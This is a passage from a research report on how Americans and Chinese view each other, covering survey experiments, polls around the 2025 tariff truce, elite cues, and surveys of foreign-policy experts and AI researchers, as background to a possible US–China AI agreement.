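Abbe suggests that Americans, whose views of China are worse than they were in 2016, might now react more like the Chinese respondents did. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment.

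Later experiments give little reason to think that a simple reminder would help. Bell and Quek (2025), in *How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?*, surveyed both publics in early 2020 and again in mid-2023. They prompted respondents to think about four things that scholars expect to reduce mutual fear:

- whether people can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones
- how far the two economies depend on each other
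- nuclear weapons, which make a war between the two countries extremely costly
- the fact that each side's fear feeds the other's

None of these survey prompts easily reduced the sense of threat, but they are a weak test of how real arrangements would affect it. Reading about defensive weapons is very different from learning that inspectors have checked the other side's weapons and found nothing forbidden.

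People who try to understand an opponent may also get it wrong. In *Effort versus accuracy*, Landau-Wells (2024) tested this in a survey experiment with 839 participants in the United States. Half explained why they considered climate change or illegal immigration dangerous, and the other half guessed the reasons of people who were worried about the same issue. Only guessers who also considered the issue dangerous were more accurate than chance, although the others' wrong guesses were closer to the truth than random answers would have been. Both issues are matters of domestic debate, but if the result carries over to foreign policy, Americans who think chip controls are harmless to ordinary Chinese people would struggle to understand why many Chinese people object.

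Taking the other side's perspective has worked better when people were already trying to cooperate. Abbe describes an experiment in which students in Zhejiang, China, decided how much money to send to a partner in a game. Thinking about the partner's point of view made them send more when the game was cooperative and less when it was competitive. In a simulated arms race with Canadian participants, pairs in which both people took the other's perspective made greater joint gains and reached more peaceful outcomes. These were small games between individuals, so they are weaker evidence about national publics than the surveys.

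In *Perspective Taking Through Partisan Eyes*, Casler and Groves asked nearly 5,000 Americans whether the United States should ratify a hypothetical agreement with China or India on climate change or nuclear proliferation. This is the closest experiment to a vote on an AI agreement. Some respondents first had to consider the agreement from the point of view of the other country's leader. They conclude that considering another country's point of view makes people more willing to support an agreement, but that attachment to a political party weakens the effect. A campaign to explain Beijing's point of view might therefore win over some Americans with weak party ties but do little to persuade committed partisans.

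## How events and leaders change opinion

Events can change how much Americans and Chinese distrust each other. In both countries, a major event has shifted poll answers by seven to ten points within weeks, though no single event has reversed the view of a large majority. Leaders also influence opinion, but less dependably. If people take their view of the other country from their own leaders, many will follow a leader who changes course to seek an agreement, but if they judge by events, they will wait to see how the other side behaves.

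### The tariff truce of May 2025

The clearest evidence from China comes from the Chicago Council and Carter Center's telephone poll, which happened to be under way when the two governments announced the truce on 12 May 2025. Kafura and colleagues compared people interviewed in the 17 days before the announcement with those interviewed after it.

| Answer | Before | After | Rise (points) | Standard error of the rise | Rise divided by standard error |
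|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The United States is a friend to China | 13% | 20% | 7 | 3.1 | 2.3 |
| China should pursue friendly cooperation with the United States | 18% | 28% | 10 | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| Trade with the United States strengthens China's security | 68% | 74% | 6 | 3.9 | 1.6 |

The last two columns depend on how many people were in each group, which the overall results make it possible to estimate. Across the whole poll, 17% called the United States a friend. If w is the share interviewed before the truce, then 13w + 20(1 − w) = 17, so w is 3/7, or about 43%. That makes roughly 429 interviews before and 573 after. With the poll's design effect of 1.77, the standard error of the seven-point rise is

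√(1.77 × (0.13 × 0.87 / 429 + 0.20 × 0.80 / 573)) ≈ 0.031

or 3.1 points. The rise is a little over two standard errors, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation, but the 95% range runs from about 1 point to 13.

Rounding makes the result less certain. The published 13% could be anywhere from 12.5% to 13.5%, and the 20% from 19.5% to 20.5%, so the unrounded rise was between 6 and 8 points. A rise of 6 points would be 1.9 standard errors, just short of the usual 1.96 threshold for statistical significance. The 43% is also approximate, because the other two questions each imply an even split and any share from 40% to 57% fits all three. The standard error hardly changes within that range.

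The rise in support for friendly cooperation is stronger evidence, while the change on trade could easily be chance. The same people answered all the questions, so the three results do not confirm one another as results from three separate polls would.

The comparison also assumes that similar people answered before and after, and that nothing else changed their answers in the meantime. Muñoz, Falcó-Gimeno and Hernández discuss these assumptions and how they can fail in *Unexpected Event during Surveys Design*. The first may not hold here because interviewers tried each number up to eight times, so people who are hard to reach would have answered later on average. Younger Chinese are more likely to call the United States a friend, so if the people who answered later were also younger, the share giving that answer would have risen even without the truce. *Nonrandom Timing, Biased Inference*,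 a thesis from the University of California, Los Angeles, examines a related problem, in which interviewers work through a country region by region, so the people interviewed before and after an event live in different places. That is less likely here because interviewers dialled random numbers across all of China.

The "after" figures average over the five weeks following the truce, when there was other news as well. The US government said on 28 May that it would revoke the visas of some Chinese students, Trump and Xi spoke by telephone on 5 June, and negotiators met in London a few days later.

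Such comparisons mislead more often than the standard formula implies. *Type I Error Inflation in Unexpected Event During Survey Designs* (Frese 2026) reports more than 40 million placebo tests on surveys from 40 countries, each treating an arbitrary date as if something had happened on it. A sound method would find a false effect in 5% of these tests, but the usual method found one more than twice as often, mainly because the mix of respondents changes during fieldwork and opinion drifts even without an event. If the true rate is 10%, the threshold for a result has to rise from 1.96 to about 2.3 standard errors from zero to keep false positives to 5%. By that standard, the "friend" result is borderline and the result on cooperation still passes.

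Answers about the other countries in the poll could help test whether the truce caused the change. If respondents also became friendlier to Japan after 12 May, the truce would be a poor explanation.

Kafura and colleagues conclude that Chinese views respond to events and could worsen if negotiations failed. They suggest that the truce mattered because most respondents saw trade as the main basis of the relationship. This is plausible, but the earlier interviews took place when tariffs were above 100%, so part of the improvement in views may have been a return to normal after a crisis.

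The poll cannot show whether the change lasted, because nobody interviewed the same people again. China Pulse began two months later and has no reading from before the truce. Zeller and colleagues found that opinion worsened between its summer and winter rounds, despite a second truce agreed in Busan on 30 October. Most of the winter interviews probably took place after that agreement, since only the first three days of the nine-week survey preceded it. Either the Busan truce had less effect than the one in May, or it did not make up for the preceding dispute over rare earths.

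### Elite cues

The May truce was both an event and a message from Beijing that relations had improved, so a survey taken around it cannot separate the effects of the two. Researchers call such a message an elite cue, meaning a signal from a leader, party or state media that people use to form their opinions. *US public opinion on cross-strait relations* traces the idea to the political scientists Richard Brody, John Zaller and Adam Berinsky. Few people have time to study export controls or the military balance around Taiwan, so they adopt the position of politicians they trust. Most of the public should therefore move in the same direction when leaders of both parties agree, and supporters of each party should move apart when the leaders disagree.

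Polls alone are weak evidence of what changes opinion. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs (2021) found that 56% of Democratic opinion leaders and 60% of Democratic voters preferred friendly cooperation with China. The voters may have followed the leaders, the leaders may have followed the voters, or both may have reacted to the same news. Experiments avoid this problem because researchers randomly assign the message each person hears.

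*Mapping the Boundaries of Elite Cues* (Guisinger and Saunders, 2016) compared messages on a range of international issues and found that their effect depended on the issue. On some issues, any message could shift opinion, even one from experts on the opposing side. On others, people responded only to messages attributed to a party. Expert endorsements could therefore build support for an agreement on an issue where the parties have not yet taken sides, but this would become harder once the agreement was known as one party's policy.

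Opinion on trade with China is now relatively partisan. *Trade Policy is Back in the News* (Guisinger 2021) reports a survey experiment conducted before and after Trump's trip to China in November 2017. Trump's followers responded strongly to his cues, and messages about trade had become less persuasive across party lines. Guisinger concludes that people's views on trade now follow their party loyalty instead of determining it.

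*Do external threats increase bipartisanship in the United States* reports an experiment in which messages about a Chinese threat made Democrats and Republicans more assertive on foreign policy to much the same degree, whoever the message came from. Based on earlier research, scholars had expected a warning from the other party to push people the opposite way. The result may not hold today, because politicians of both parties were criticising China at the time and their voters have since moved far apart. The experiment also tested only warnings, and a politician's opponents might be less ready to believe reassurance.

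*How promise-breaking in trade rhetoric shapes attitudes toward bilateral US–China trade cooperation* reports experiments in the United States and China that measured trust directly. People who read that a trading partner had broken its promises considered that country less trustworthy. The effect was generally similar whichever country was accused, which suggests that people were responding more to the alleged conduct than to the country's name. In another part of the study that varied several features of a country's description at once, criticism on military affairs and human rights also affected support for trade cooperation. An accusation of cheating could damage trust in an AI agreement in the same way, whether or not the accusation was true.

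In China, the obvious source of cues is the official media. *Public Responses to Foreign Protectionism* (2022) reports three survey experiments conducted in China during the trade war. The People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, published far more articles about trade around the second experiment than around the other two. In that experiment, people who followed the news more closely gave more protectionist responses when told about foreign trade barriers aimed at particular countries. How closely people followed the news made no significant difference to their responses to the experiment's other two messages. Heavy coverage may therefore have strengthened one reaction, but the evidence for a general effect is weak.

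### Why American opinion fell

Americans' opinion of China had already fallen before Covid-19, and the pandemic deepened the fall. In Pew telephone polls reported by Silver and Clancy, the share with a favourable view of China fell from 37% to 20% among Republicans and from 40% to 30% among Democrats between the spring of 2018 and the spring of 2019. It barely changed in either party over the next year. It then fell by another eight points among Republicans and five among Democrats between the spring and summer of 2020, as the virus spread and Trump blamed Beijing for it.

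The first drop coincided with the trade war, and Trump's voters shifted most, as the theory of elite cues predicts. But Democrats also shifted, by ten points, when few of them trusted Trump, and the difference between the two groups' changes is small enough to be due to chance. Democrats may have been following their own party's politicians, many of whom were also critical of China, or reacting to the trade war itself.

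The theory fits the previous year less well. Trump spent the 2016 campaign accusing China of cheating American workers, yet the share of Republicans with a favourable view of China rose from 29% in spring 2016 to 38% a year later. It also rose by seven points between spring 2024 and spring 2025, when Trump won again. People may find a rival less alarming once a president they trust is dealing with it. But Democrats' views also improved, by six points in the first period and five in the second, so this can be only part of the explanation.

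American opinion of China also fell before Trump entered politics. In Pew's telephone polls, the share of Americans with a favourable view of China dropped from 52% in 2011 to 35% in 2014, then partly recovered to 43% in 2017. The decline after 2018 was deeper and lasted longer.

The Chinese balloon of February 2023 can explain little of the decline in American views of China, because the share of Americans with a favourable view in Pew's polls had almost reached its low a year earlier. The share calling China an enemy rose from 25% in March 2022 to 38% in spring 2023, but most of that rise reversed a brief dip, since the share had been 35% in January 2022, before Russia invaded Ukraine.

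That dip is the best evidence that attention to one adversary can change how people describe another. Between January and March 2022, the share calling China an enemy fell from 52% to 42% among Republicans and from 22% to 12% among Democrats. No leader of either party was asking Americans to think better of China, and the share with a favourable view was lower that spring than a year earlier. The most likely explanation is that Russia's invasion changed what people meant by "enemy", because China looked less like one compared with a country that had just started a major war.

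### Why it recovered

Part of the recovery since 2023 extends beyond the United States. The Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed more than 45,000 people in 37 countries between February and May 2026. Views of China were near historic lows in many countries during the pandemic but have since improved, reaching new highs in some. Confidence in Xi has also become more widespread. American party politics cannot account for a change on that scale, but fading anger over Covid-19 could, as could a loss of goodwill towards the United States that made China look better by comparison.

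Other enemies may have drawn attention away from China again. Yeung, reporting for CNN in April 2026, noted that the warming came while the Trump administration was at war with adversaries and in trade disputes with friends. The 2022 episode makes this a reasonable explanation for part of the fall in the share calling China an enemy. It is a weaker explanation for favourability, which did not rise in 2022 but has almost doubled since 2023.

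Yeung also connects the warming with growing curiosity about Chinese culture on Western social media. Young people use these platforms most and have friendlier views of China, but they were already friendlier before the recent interest, and older Americans have warmed as well. People who already like China are also more likely to watch videos about it. To show that the videos change opinion, researchers would have to follow the same people over time or randomly assign who watches them.

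*China hawks are losing the public opinion battle*, an opinion piece in Responsible Statecraft, gives more weight to a generation's disillusionment with American power. New adults can account for very little of the change in opinion, though young Americans may well be disillusioned. About one American adult in twenty has turned 18 since 2023. In 2026, Pew found a 15-point gap between adults under and over 50. If the new adults replaced older people and were 15 points more favourable to China, the national favourable share would rise by less than one point, whereas Pew has recorded a rise of 13 points.

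Democrats' reaction against Trump explains more, at least on policy. Their support for cooperation fell by 13 points between the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' 2021 report and 2024, while Biden was competing hard with China. By July 2025, six months after Trump's return, it had more than recovered. The Council suggests that many Democrats accepted competition when their own president led it but were unwilling to give Trump the benefit of the doubt. It adds that Democrats and independents had become more worried about corruption and the weakening of democracy at home than about threats from abroad.

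Opposition to Trump could have started Democrats' shift toward cooperation with China. Their support for cooperation had jumped by July 2025, when Trump's policy still looked like confrontation, and it was still about as high in July 2026, after the Beijing summit. Responsible Statecraft objects that Democrats who simply opposed whatever Trump did would have turned against China now that he is improving relations with Beijing. But people may keep a view after their reason for adopting it has gone.

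Concern about prices is another explanation, and it applies to both parties. The share of Americans who wanted to cut trade with China significantly, even at greater cost to consumers, fell from 57% in 2021 to 34% in 2025. It fell by 27 points among Democrats and 28 among independents, but also by 20 among Republicans, who had no wish to oppose Trump. Republican support for higher tariffs on Chinese goods fell from 78% to 67% between 2024 and 2025, while Trump was raising them, which suggests that even loyal followers can turn against a leader's policy if they expect to pay for it. By the spring of 2026, 66% of Americans said that the tariffs had been bad for the American economy, according to the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, although MAGA Republicans considered the policy a success.

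Trump's turn to summit diplomacy is the most direct test of whether a leader can lower distrust, and the results so far are mixed. Kafura notes that the public's shift towards cooperation matches the direction Trump has taken since the Beijing summit of May 2026, but that most MAGA Republicans have not joined it. If they follow Trump's cues as closely as Guisinger's experiment implies, they should have been the first to move. However, they had little time to do so before the July survey, and the cues were inconsistent because the administration kept most technology restrictions. Trump's diplomacy may have had a partial effect, since support for cooperation rose among Republicans as a whole, but that rise also covers the ten months before the summit.

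YouGov polled Americans on 18–22 May 2026, days after that summit. Xi's net favourability, the favourable share minus the unfavourable share, was −28, up from −44 in January. Asked which was more important, 34% chose taking a strong stand against a Chinese takeover of Taiwan by force and 36% chose maintaining good relations with China. In 2023 the figures were 51% and 24%. Democrats and Republicans now gave similar answers, so loyalty or opposition to Trump cannot fully explain the change. YouGov had not asked the Taiwan question between those two polls, so much of the change may have happened before the summit.

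Opinion of China did not warm further in YouGov's polls after the later summits. In May, 22% called China friendly or an ally and 54% called it unfriendly or an enemy. In YouGov's poll of 20–23 November, after Trump and Xi had met twice more, the figures were 21% and 60%. The six-point rise in the unfriendly or enemy share is close to what chance could produce in opt-in samples of this kind. The November poll also came a week after the Commerce Department tightened its chip restrictions.

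## Surveys of foreign-policy experts and AI researchers

Most American China specialists doubt that either government will fully keep the promises it has made to the other. Chinese specialists are harder to survey, and there appears to be no good survey of what AI researchers in China think of the United States. These groups are small, but leaders would depend on such people to draft an AI agreement and judge whether the other side was keeping it.

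### How expert surveys differ from public polls

Pollsters can sample the American public from a list of postal addresses that covers nearly everyone, but no comparable list exists for China specialists or AI researchers, so they must first decide who counts as an expert. For a January 2025 survey about Taiwan, the Washington think tank Defense Priorities compiled 162 names from sources that included testimony to a congressional commission on China and articles in *Foreign Affairs* and academic security journals. It left out witnesses who dealt only with economics or technology, which was reasonable for that topic, but a survey about AI would need some of them.

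The Teaching, Research and International Policy project (TRIP) at William & Mary, a university in Virginia, tried to contact every international relations scholar employed at an American college or university for *Snap Poll 17* (Entringer Garcia Blanes, Peterson and colleagues, 2022). Its list covers only academics, who seldom take part in negotiations.

Experts also choose whether to answer, and those who do may have the strongest opinions or the most spare time. In surveys of the public, pollsters can partly correct for this by weighting the sample to match the census, but no census of China specialists exists.

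Samples of experts are often small as well. If 79 people were a simple random sample, the margin of error would be

1.96 × √(0.25 / 79) ≈ 0.11

or 11 percentage points. Experts who volunteer are not a random sample, so even this figure is only a rough guide to how much chance could matter.

Serving officials, whose opinions matter most, seldom answer surveys because a frank answer could embarrass their government or reveal its negotiating position. Pollsters therefore often survey former officials, who can speak more freely but no longer see intelligence or make decisions.

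### What American China specialists expect

The China Power Project at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, surveyed former US officials and China specialists online from 1 to 18 December 2025. *Surveying the Experts* (Lin, Hart and colleagues, 2026) reports that 79 people answered. Most had worked in the field for over 20 years and were proficient in Mandarin.

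Lin and colleagues asked the experts which side would keep the commitments it made when Trump and Xi met in Busan in October 2025. The United States had agreed to lower tariffs and suspend an export-control rule, and China had agreed to buy American farm goods and suspend its harshest controls on rare earths. This question measures trust more directly than any that pollsters regularly ask the public.

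| Expectation | Published share | Number of people this implies |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides will keep all their commitments | 3% | 2 |
| The United States will keep its commitments and China will not | 13% | 10 |
| China will keep its commitments and the United States will not | 0% | 0 |
| Both will keep some and fall short on others | just over half | 40 |
| Neither side is likely to keep its commitments | 34% | 27 |

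The last column shows the only whole number of respondents, out of 79, that matches each published percentage, assuming everyone answered. Lin and colleagues describe the 3% as one respondent, but one in 79 would be 1.3%, so they probably meant two.

On these figures, two of the 79 experts expected Beijing to keep all its commitments and 12 expected Washington to. The experts trusted their own government more, but the large majority expected neither government to keep all its commitments. Lin and colleagues suggest that the doubts about China may come from the Phase One deal of 2020, under which China bought only 58% of the American exports it had promised to buy. No one asked Chinese specialists the same question, and they might well consider Beijing more reliable.

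The experts also judged how China sees the United States. None thought China sees it as a close partner, and 5% thought China sees it as a normal partner to cooperate and compete with. About half chose "strategic competitor", and almost as many chose "adversary". These are Americans' beliefs about Chinese thinking, and the respondents presumably had Chinese leaders in mind more than the Chinese public.

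About 65% of the experts said China's strategy in the trade war combined offensive and defensive measures, while 27% called it primarily offensive and fewer than 10% mainly defensive. In the 2016 experiments on security dilemma thinking, by contrast, members of both publics tended to see the other side as acting offensively. The experts may have been better informed about why China acted, but they were also judging a real trade dispute, while the public had been judging hypothetical military events.

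Although the leaders had just agreed to a truce, 57% of the experts disagreed that relations were more stable than a year earlier, and 26% agreed. About a third expected relations to become more cooperative in 2026, a third expected more antagonism, and a third expected little change. Trump and Xi have since met three times and extended the truce, so the third who expected more cooperation have been the closest so far.

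Of the experts, 41% thought the risk of a war between the United States and China over Taiwan in the next three years was higher than a year earlier, 24% thought it was lower and 35% saw no change. In a random sample of 79, a 17-point gap between two answers to the same question would have a standard error of about 9 points, so the lead for "higher" is suggestive at best. The experts agreed more about how Beijing reads American policy. About 68% said that China considered the United States less committed to defending Taiwan than a year before, and 77% said that Beijing believed Washington would make at least minor concessions on Taiwan. When asked where Chinese military escalation was most likely in 2026, more chose the South China Sea (43%) than the Taiwan Strait (33%).

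None of the survey's 17 questions was about AI. The survey also has no earlier round for comparison, because China Power's 2022 and 2024 expert surveys asked about Taiwan rather than US-China relations as a whole.

### Opinion leaders, scholars and the public

The longest American record comes from the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, which has surveyed foreign-policy opinion leaders since 1978. It looks for people with unusual influence on or knowledge of foreign policy, including staff in Congress and executive agencies, academics, journalists, business people, and members of think tanks, religious institutions and labour unions. Its *2020 Opinion Leaders Survey* had 781 respondents, *2022 Opinion Leaders Survey* (Kafura, Smeltz and colleagues) had 493, and *2024 Opinion Leaders Survey* (Smeltz, Kafura and colleagues) had 471.

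Comparing these rounds is risky because the mix of professions can change. Suppose a survey includes only congressional staff and academics, and 70% of the staff and 50% of the academics favour some policy. If academics make up 30% of the sample, overall support is 64%. If they make up half the sample in the next round, support drops to 60% even though nobody has changed their mind.

In 2020 the Chicago Council on Global Affairs asked leaders and the public some of the same questions about China. Its *Divisions on US-China Policy* found that both groups were divided by party over how great a threat China posed and what to do about it. Leaders and voters in the same party sometimes gave very similar answers. For example, the gap between Democratic leaders and Democratic voters on cooperation with China was small enough to be due to chance.

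In 2020, leaders supported an American defence of Taiwan while the public opposed it, but in 2021 a narrow majority of the public supported sending troops.

Academics' views on defending Taiwan are closer to the public's than to those of other opinion leaders, so whether "experts" appear to favour or oppose it depends on which experts the pollster asked. Shortly after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, a survey of American international relations experts found more support than before for various responses to a Chinese attack on Taiwan, but very little for direct military intervention, as Focus Taiwan reported.

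Scholars and the public have agreed on several other policies. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs compared 812 scholars whom TRIP polled between 28 April and 3 May 2021 with a public sample from July 2020. In both groups, 86% supported sanctions on Chinese officials responsible for human rights abuses. Both groups also supported arms control and restrictions on high-tech business with China. This combination resembles the mixed policy that most Americans chose in July 2025. The two surveys were nine months apart, with a change of president in between, so small differences between them would mean little.

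TRIP's more recent polls have dealt mainly with other subjects. *Snap Poll 22 Report* (Peterson, Powers and Tierney, 2025) covered Trump's first 100 days back in office, among other topics, and *Snap Poll 24 Report* (Entringer Garcia Blanes, Peterson and colleagues, 2026) covered the war with Iran.

Agreement between experts and the public on a policy does not show that they would react alike to new information. To test this, researchers run the same experiment on a sample of political elites and a sample of the public. They might tell a random half of each group that a rival has broken a promise and measure how much support for a treaty falls. If support falls from 70% to 60% among elites and from 50% to 40% among the public, the information has had the same effect on both groups, even though elites support the treaty more.

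Joshua Kertzer, a political scientist who also worked on the security dilemma experiments, combined 162 such pairs of results in a meta-analysis, *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior*. He concluded that political scientists overstate how differently elites and ordinary people make decisions. This is some reason to think that experiments on the public, such as those on broken trade promises, are also evidence about policymakers. The finding is weaker evidence about Chinese officials, because researchers can seldom recruit them for experiments.

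Kertzer also analysed 12 rounds of foreign-policy surveys of elites and the public. He attributed many of the differences in opinion to the make-up of the two groups rather than to expertise. For example, if 60% of graduates and 40% of other people supported arms control with China, a group of leaders who all had degrees would show 60% support, while a public in which 35% had degrees would show 47%. This 13-point gap would appear even though the leaders were no more likely than other graduates to support arms control.

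### Chinese international relations scholars

Surveys of China's foreign-policy specialists are rare and mostly old. In Beijing in the summer of 2012, the political scientists Huiyun Feng and Kai He surveyed Chinese scholars who study relations with the United States. They report in *America in the Eyes of America Watchers* that almost half of the scholars expected the United States to remain the leading world power for the next ten years. A large majority also considered China a rising great power, especially economically. More than half named Asian military issues, such as the South China Sea, as the most difficult problem between the two countries.

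American specialists still ranked the South China Sea first among likely flashpoints in 2025, so the two groups seem to have shared that concern. But Feng and He asked about the hardest problem in the relationship, while CSIS asked where Chinese forces were most likely to escalate. Feng and He's survey also dates from 2012, before Xi took power and years before the trade war and the chip restrictions.

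Feng and He, with Xiaojun Li, later surveyed scholars at an academic conference in Beijing every year from 2014 to 2017. Conferences are a practical way to reach specialists when no list of them exists, but the sample leaves out people who did not attend. The surveys also ended before the trade war, so they do not cover how Chinese experts reacted to the decline in relations that followed.

At least one project has surveyed elites in both countries together. American and Chinese institutions launched the US-China Security Perceptions Project in 2011 (Carnegie Endowment, 2013). It surveyed people from government, business, academia, the military and the media, then held workshops in Beijing and Washington to discuss the results. Those results are far too old to describe opinion today, but the range of professions makes the project a good model for a survey on AI, because an AI agreement would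 involve most of the same groups.

Chinese scholars' views may reveal something about government policy even when the scholars cannot speak freely. *Chinese Scholarly Perspectives on the US-Promoted Indo-Pacific Concept and Strategy*, from the Dutch think tank HCSS, cites the argument that these scholars are useful to study because they work within limits set by the Communist Party's propaganda authorities. If many of them begin to argue openly for a policy, the authorities have presumably decided to tolerate the idea, and the government may be considering it.

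If this argument is right, Chinese scholars' answers are better evidence of what Beijing permits than of what the scholars privately believe. A scholar risks more than an ordinary respondent by departing from the official line, because colleagues may be able to guess who gave the answer. Think tank staff are often tied directly to a ministry, so their answers may be even closer to official policy. That could be useful to an American negotiator, because the Chinese government would have to keep any agreement.

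### Whom AI researchers trust

AI researchers know more than diplomats about what an agreement could restrict and how a country might cheat. The best evidence on whom they trust is a seven-year-old survey of 524 researchers who had a paper accepted at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading AI conferences. A team of social scientists ran the survey in September and October 2019 and asked respondents how far they trusted various organisations to shape the development and use of AI in the public interest.

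The researchers had high trust in international and scientific organisations, moderate trust in most Western technology companies, and little trust in national militaries, Chinese technology companies or Facebook. Their distrust only partly followed national lines, since it included the American company Facebook and their own countries' militaries. The previous year, more than 3,000 Google employees had petitioned against the company's work on Project Maven, a computer vision project for the US Department of Defense. The American public, by contrast, ranked the US military in 2018 among the institutions it trusted most to develop AI.

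Those results could be out of date. In 2019 the United States had not yet restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, and neither country had a chatbot with a mass audience. Chinese companies have since released many of the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Researchers who now use these models every day may trust the companies more, or may worry more about what China's government could do with the same technology.

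No survey published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the question about governments, militaries and companies in both countries. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent survey of the field. In June 2024, the team emailed 99,516 authors whose names came from papers in an online research archive. The final dataset contains 4,260 people. Of the 3,765 who named the country where they worked, 25% were in the United States and 8%, or about 300, were in China.

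The published response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the questionnaire. Only 5.3% of the people invited finished it, and 4.3% are in the final dataset. With 4,260 respondents, the usual formula gives a margin of error of 1.5 points, but this understates the possible error because it ignores differences between respondents and nonrespondents. If the 96% of invited authors missing from the data differ from the respondents by ten points on some question, the result will be wrong by almost ten points, however many people answered.

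O'Donovan and colleagues asked an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and sorted the 3,718 answers into categories. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%) and misinformation (8.8%). Only 0.2%, or about seven people, were most worried about geopolitics, such as AI leading to a new cold war. Existential risk, the danger that AI causes an irreversible catastrophe, was named by 3.4%.

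Researchers may distrust the rival country despite the low figure for geopolitics, because each respondent could name only one main worry. Someone deeply suspicious of China or the United States might still have written about jobs or fake news. Some concerns about governments also ended up in other categories. One answer that O'Donovan and colleagues give as an example of malicious use mentions armed forces alongside other bad actors. The survey suggests that in the summer of 2024, few researchers thought first of relations between countries when asked about AI's dangers.

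The same researchers were much less supportive of government funding for military AI than for AI in healthcare and education. This is consistent with the low trust in militaries in 2019, although people can oppose more military funding for other reasons. A small majority (51%) agreed that artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of what people can, is inevitable. Those who agreed were more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible, but also more likely to name existential risk or the difficulty of controlling AI as their main worry.

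Other surveys of AI experts have focused on forecasts, risks and domestic regulation. O'Donovan and colleagues mention a 2023 survey that asked 2,778 researchers for predictions, including the probability of human extinction, and a Pew survey of 1,013 AI experts. Pew surveyed only experts living in the United States, so it had no respondents working in China.

Surveys of AI risk specialists also have few Chinese respondents. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 experts, a method in which participants answer the same questions more than once and can reconsider after seeing a summary of the group's answers. Of the 211 who gave a region, 91 were in North America and 17 in all of Asia, so at most 17 of them worked in China. Only nine participants said they worked for a company developing the most advanced models.

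*How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, a survey by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, asked about an agreement between the two countries as part of a forecast to 2035. When asked what would be most likely to prompt a binding multilateral agreement on AI, respondents most often named a deal between the United States and China. They also expected different markets and governments to adopt competing standards. A respondent could give both answers and still doubt that Washington and Beijing will ever reach a deal, or that either would honour one.

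### The missing researchers in China

China's share of respondents in these surveys is far below its share of the field. The Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional body for computer scientists, published roughly 40,000 articles in 2025. The corresponding authors for 40% of them were based in China, double the 2020 share, according to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026). Tsinghua University was the most common affiliation among authors with papers accepted at the 2025 NeurIPS conference, ahead of Google, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. Peking University and the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences came next.

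The 40% covers all of computer science and counts articles, not people, so it is only a rough estimate of China's share of AI researchers. It still shows how much the missing researchers could matter. If researchers in China made up 40% of the field but 8% of a sample, and their answers differed from everyone else's by 20 points, the published result would be off by

(0.40 − 0.08) × 20 = 6.4

percentage points. Weighting could correct this error if the 300 or so respondents in China were typical of their colleagues. They probably weren't. O’Donovan and colleagues offered the questionnaire only in English and invited only people who had published in English. Researchers who read and write mainly in Chinese, or whose employers do not let them publish, had little or no chance of taking part.

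A survey's Chinese respondents may also include people who work outside China. KrASIA cites a Paulson Institute study which found that 38% of top AI researchers at American organisations were Chinese. A survey that sorts people by workplace would count these researchers as American. Their views could be especially useful, since many know both research communities well, but they may also be wary of criticising either government.

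These surveys may become even less representative if the two research communities have less to do with each other. The Wire China reports that the share of papers Chinese and American researchers write together has been falling. It also quotes a scientist on the organising committee of NeurIPS 2026, who wrote on the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu, "We cannot always tie our destiny to rules formulated by others." If more researchers in China turn to Chinese conferences and journals, surveys that take names from international ones will reach fewer of them.

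The remaining evidence about researchers in China is indirect. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) is based on interviews about whether AI could soon improve itself at an accelerating pace, known as an intelligence explosion. Interviewees who knew the Chinese research community reported widespread scepticism. A professor from China said that people on the social media platform Weibo thought the idea impossible or years away, and that Chinese AI companies concentrated on applications. If researchers in China consider extreme dangers remote, they may see less need for an agreement to prevent them. But these are a handful of people's impressions of what others think, and AI has advanced quickly since the interviews.

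A poll of students at elite Chinese universities found more interest in cooperation. The Jamestown Foundation's *Survey*, which also appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that 60.7% believed AI would not be developed safely unless China and the United States cooperated. About 26% thought it would be safe whatever the level of cooperation. The students were less supportive of a pause in AI development than Americans were in polls from 2023. Some of them may become researchers, but most students know much less than researchers about how developers make AI safe. A student can also believe that cooperation is necessary without trusting the United States to cooperate.

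Joint statements by scientists give a different impression from the interviews. Prominent American and Chinese experts have warned publicly that AI systems could escape human control, and some have signed the same appeals for international safeguards. These statements show that influential people in both countries are willing to endorse this position, but not how common it is, because people who disagree do not sign and nobody records how many were asked. Chinese scientists may also sign only when an appeal fits official policy.

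The same caution applies to regular meetings between experts. CISS, the Tsinghua institute that also polls the Chinese public, has held 14 rounds of talks on AI and security with Brookings since October 2019. The two sides have also published reports to help each other understand AI terms. The participants may have come to trust one another, but the organisers selected them, and they have spent far more time with their counterparts than most researchers have. Company leaders are an even smaller group. At the World Economic Forum in 2026, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both favoured slower AI development but doubted whether an international agreement was feasible, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026).

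That paper proposes surveying AI experts in the United States and China about which risks they believe in and which remedies they consider most promising. It predicts contradictory answers with no clear majority, but also some unexpected agreement between experts in the two countries. To reach the researchers whom earlier surveys missed, the organisers would need a Chinese-language questionnaire and names from both Chinese and international publications. They would probably also need official approval under China's rules on foreign surveys. They could add the 2019 question about governments, militaries and companies, and the CSIS question about which side would keep its commitments.

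## What the two publics say about AI and an AI agreement

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast, and many want the United States to stay ahead of China. Pollsters have often asked Americans about both subjects, but hardly ever about an AI agreement with China. Nobody appears to have published a poll asking the general public in China about such an agreement with the United States.

Fear of AI and a wish to stay ahead are both poor guides to whether people would accept an agreement. People who tell a pollster that AI is dangerous may worry that it will escape human control, which is a reason to want limits on both countries, or they may worry about Chinese AI weapons and want American companies to move faster. A wish to stay ahead is just as ambiguous, because the leading country could sign an agreement that preserves its lead.

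### How worried Americans are about AI

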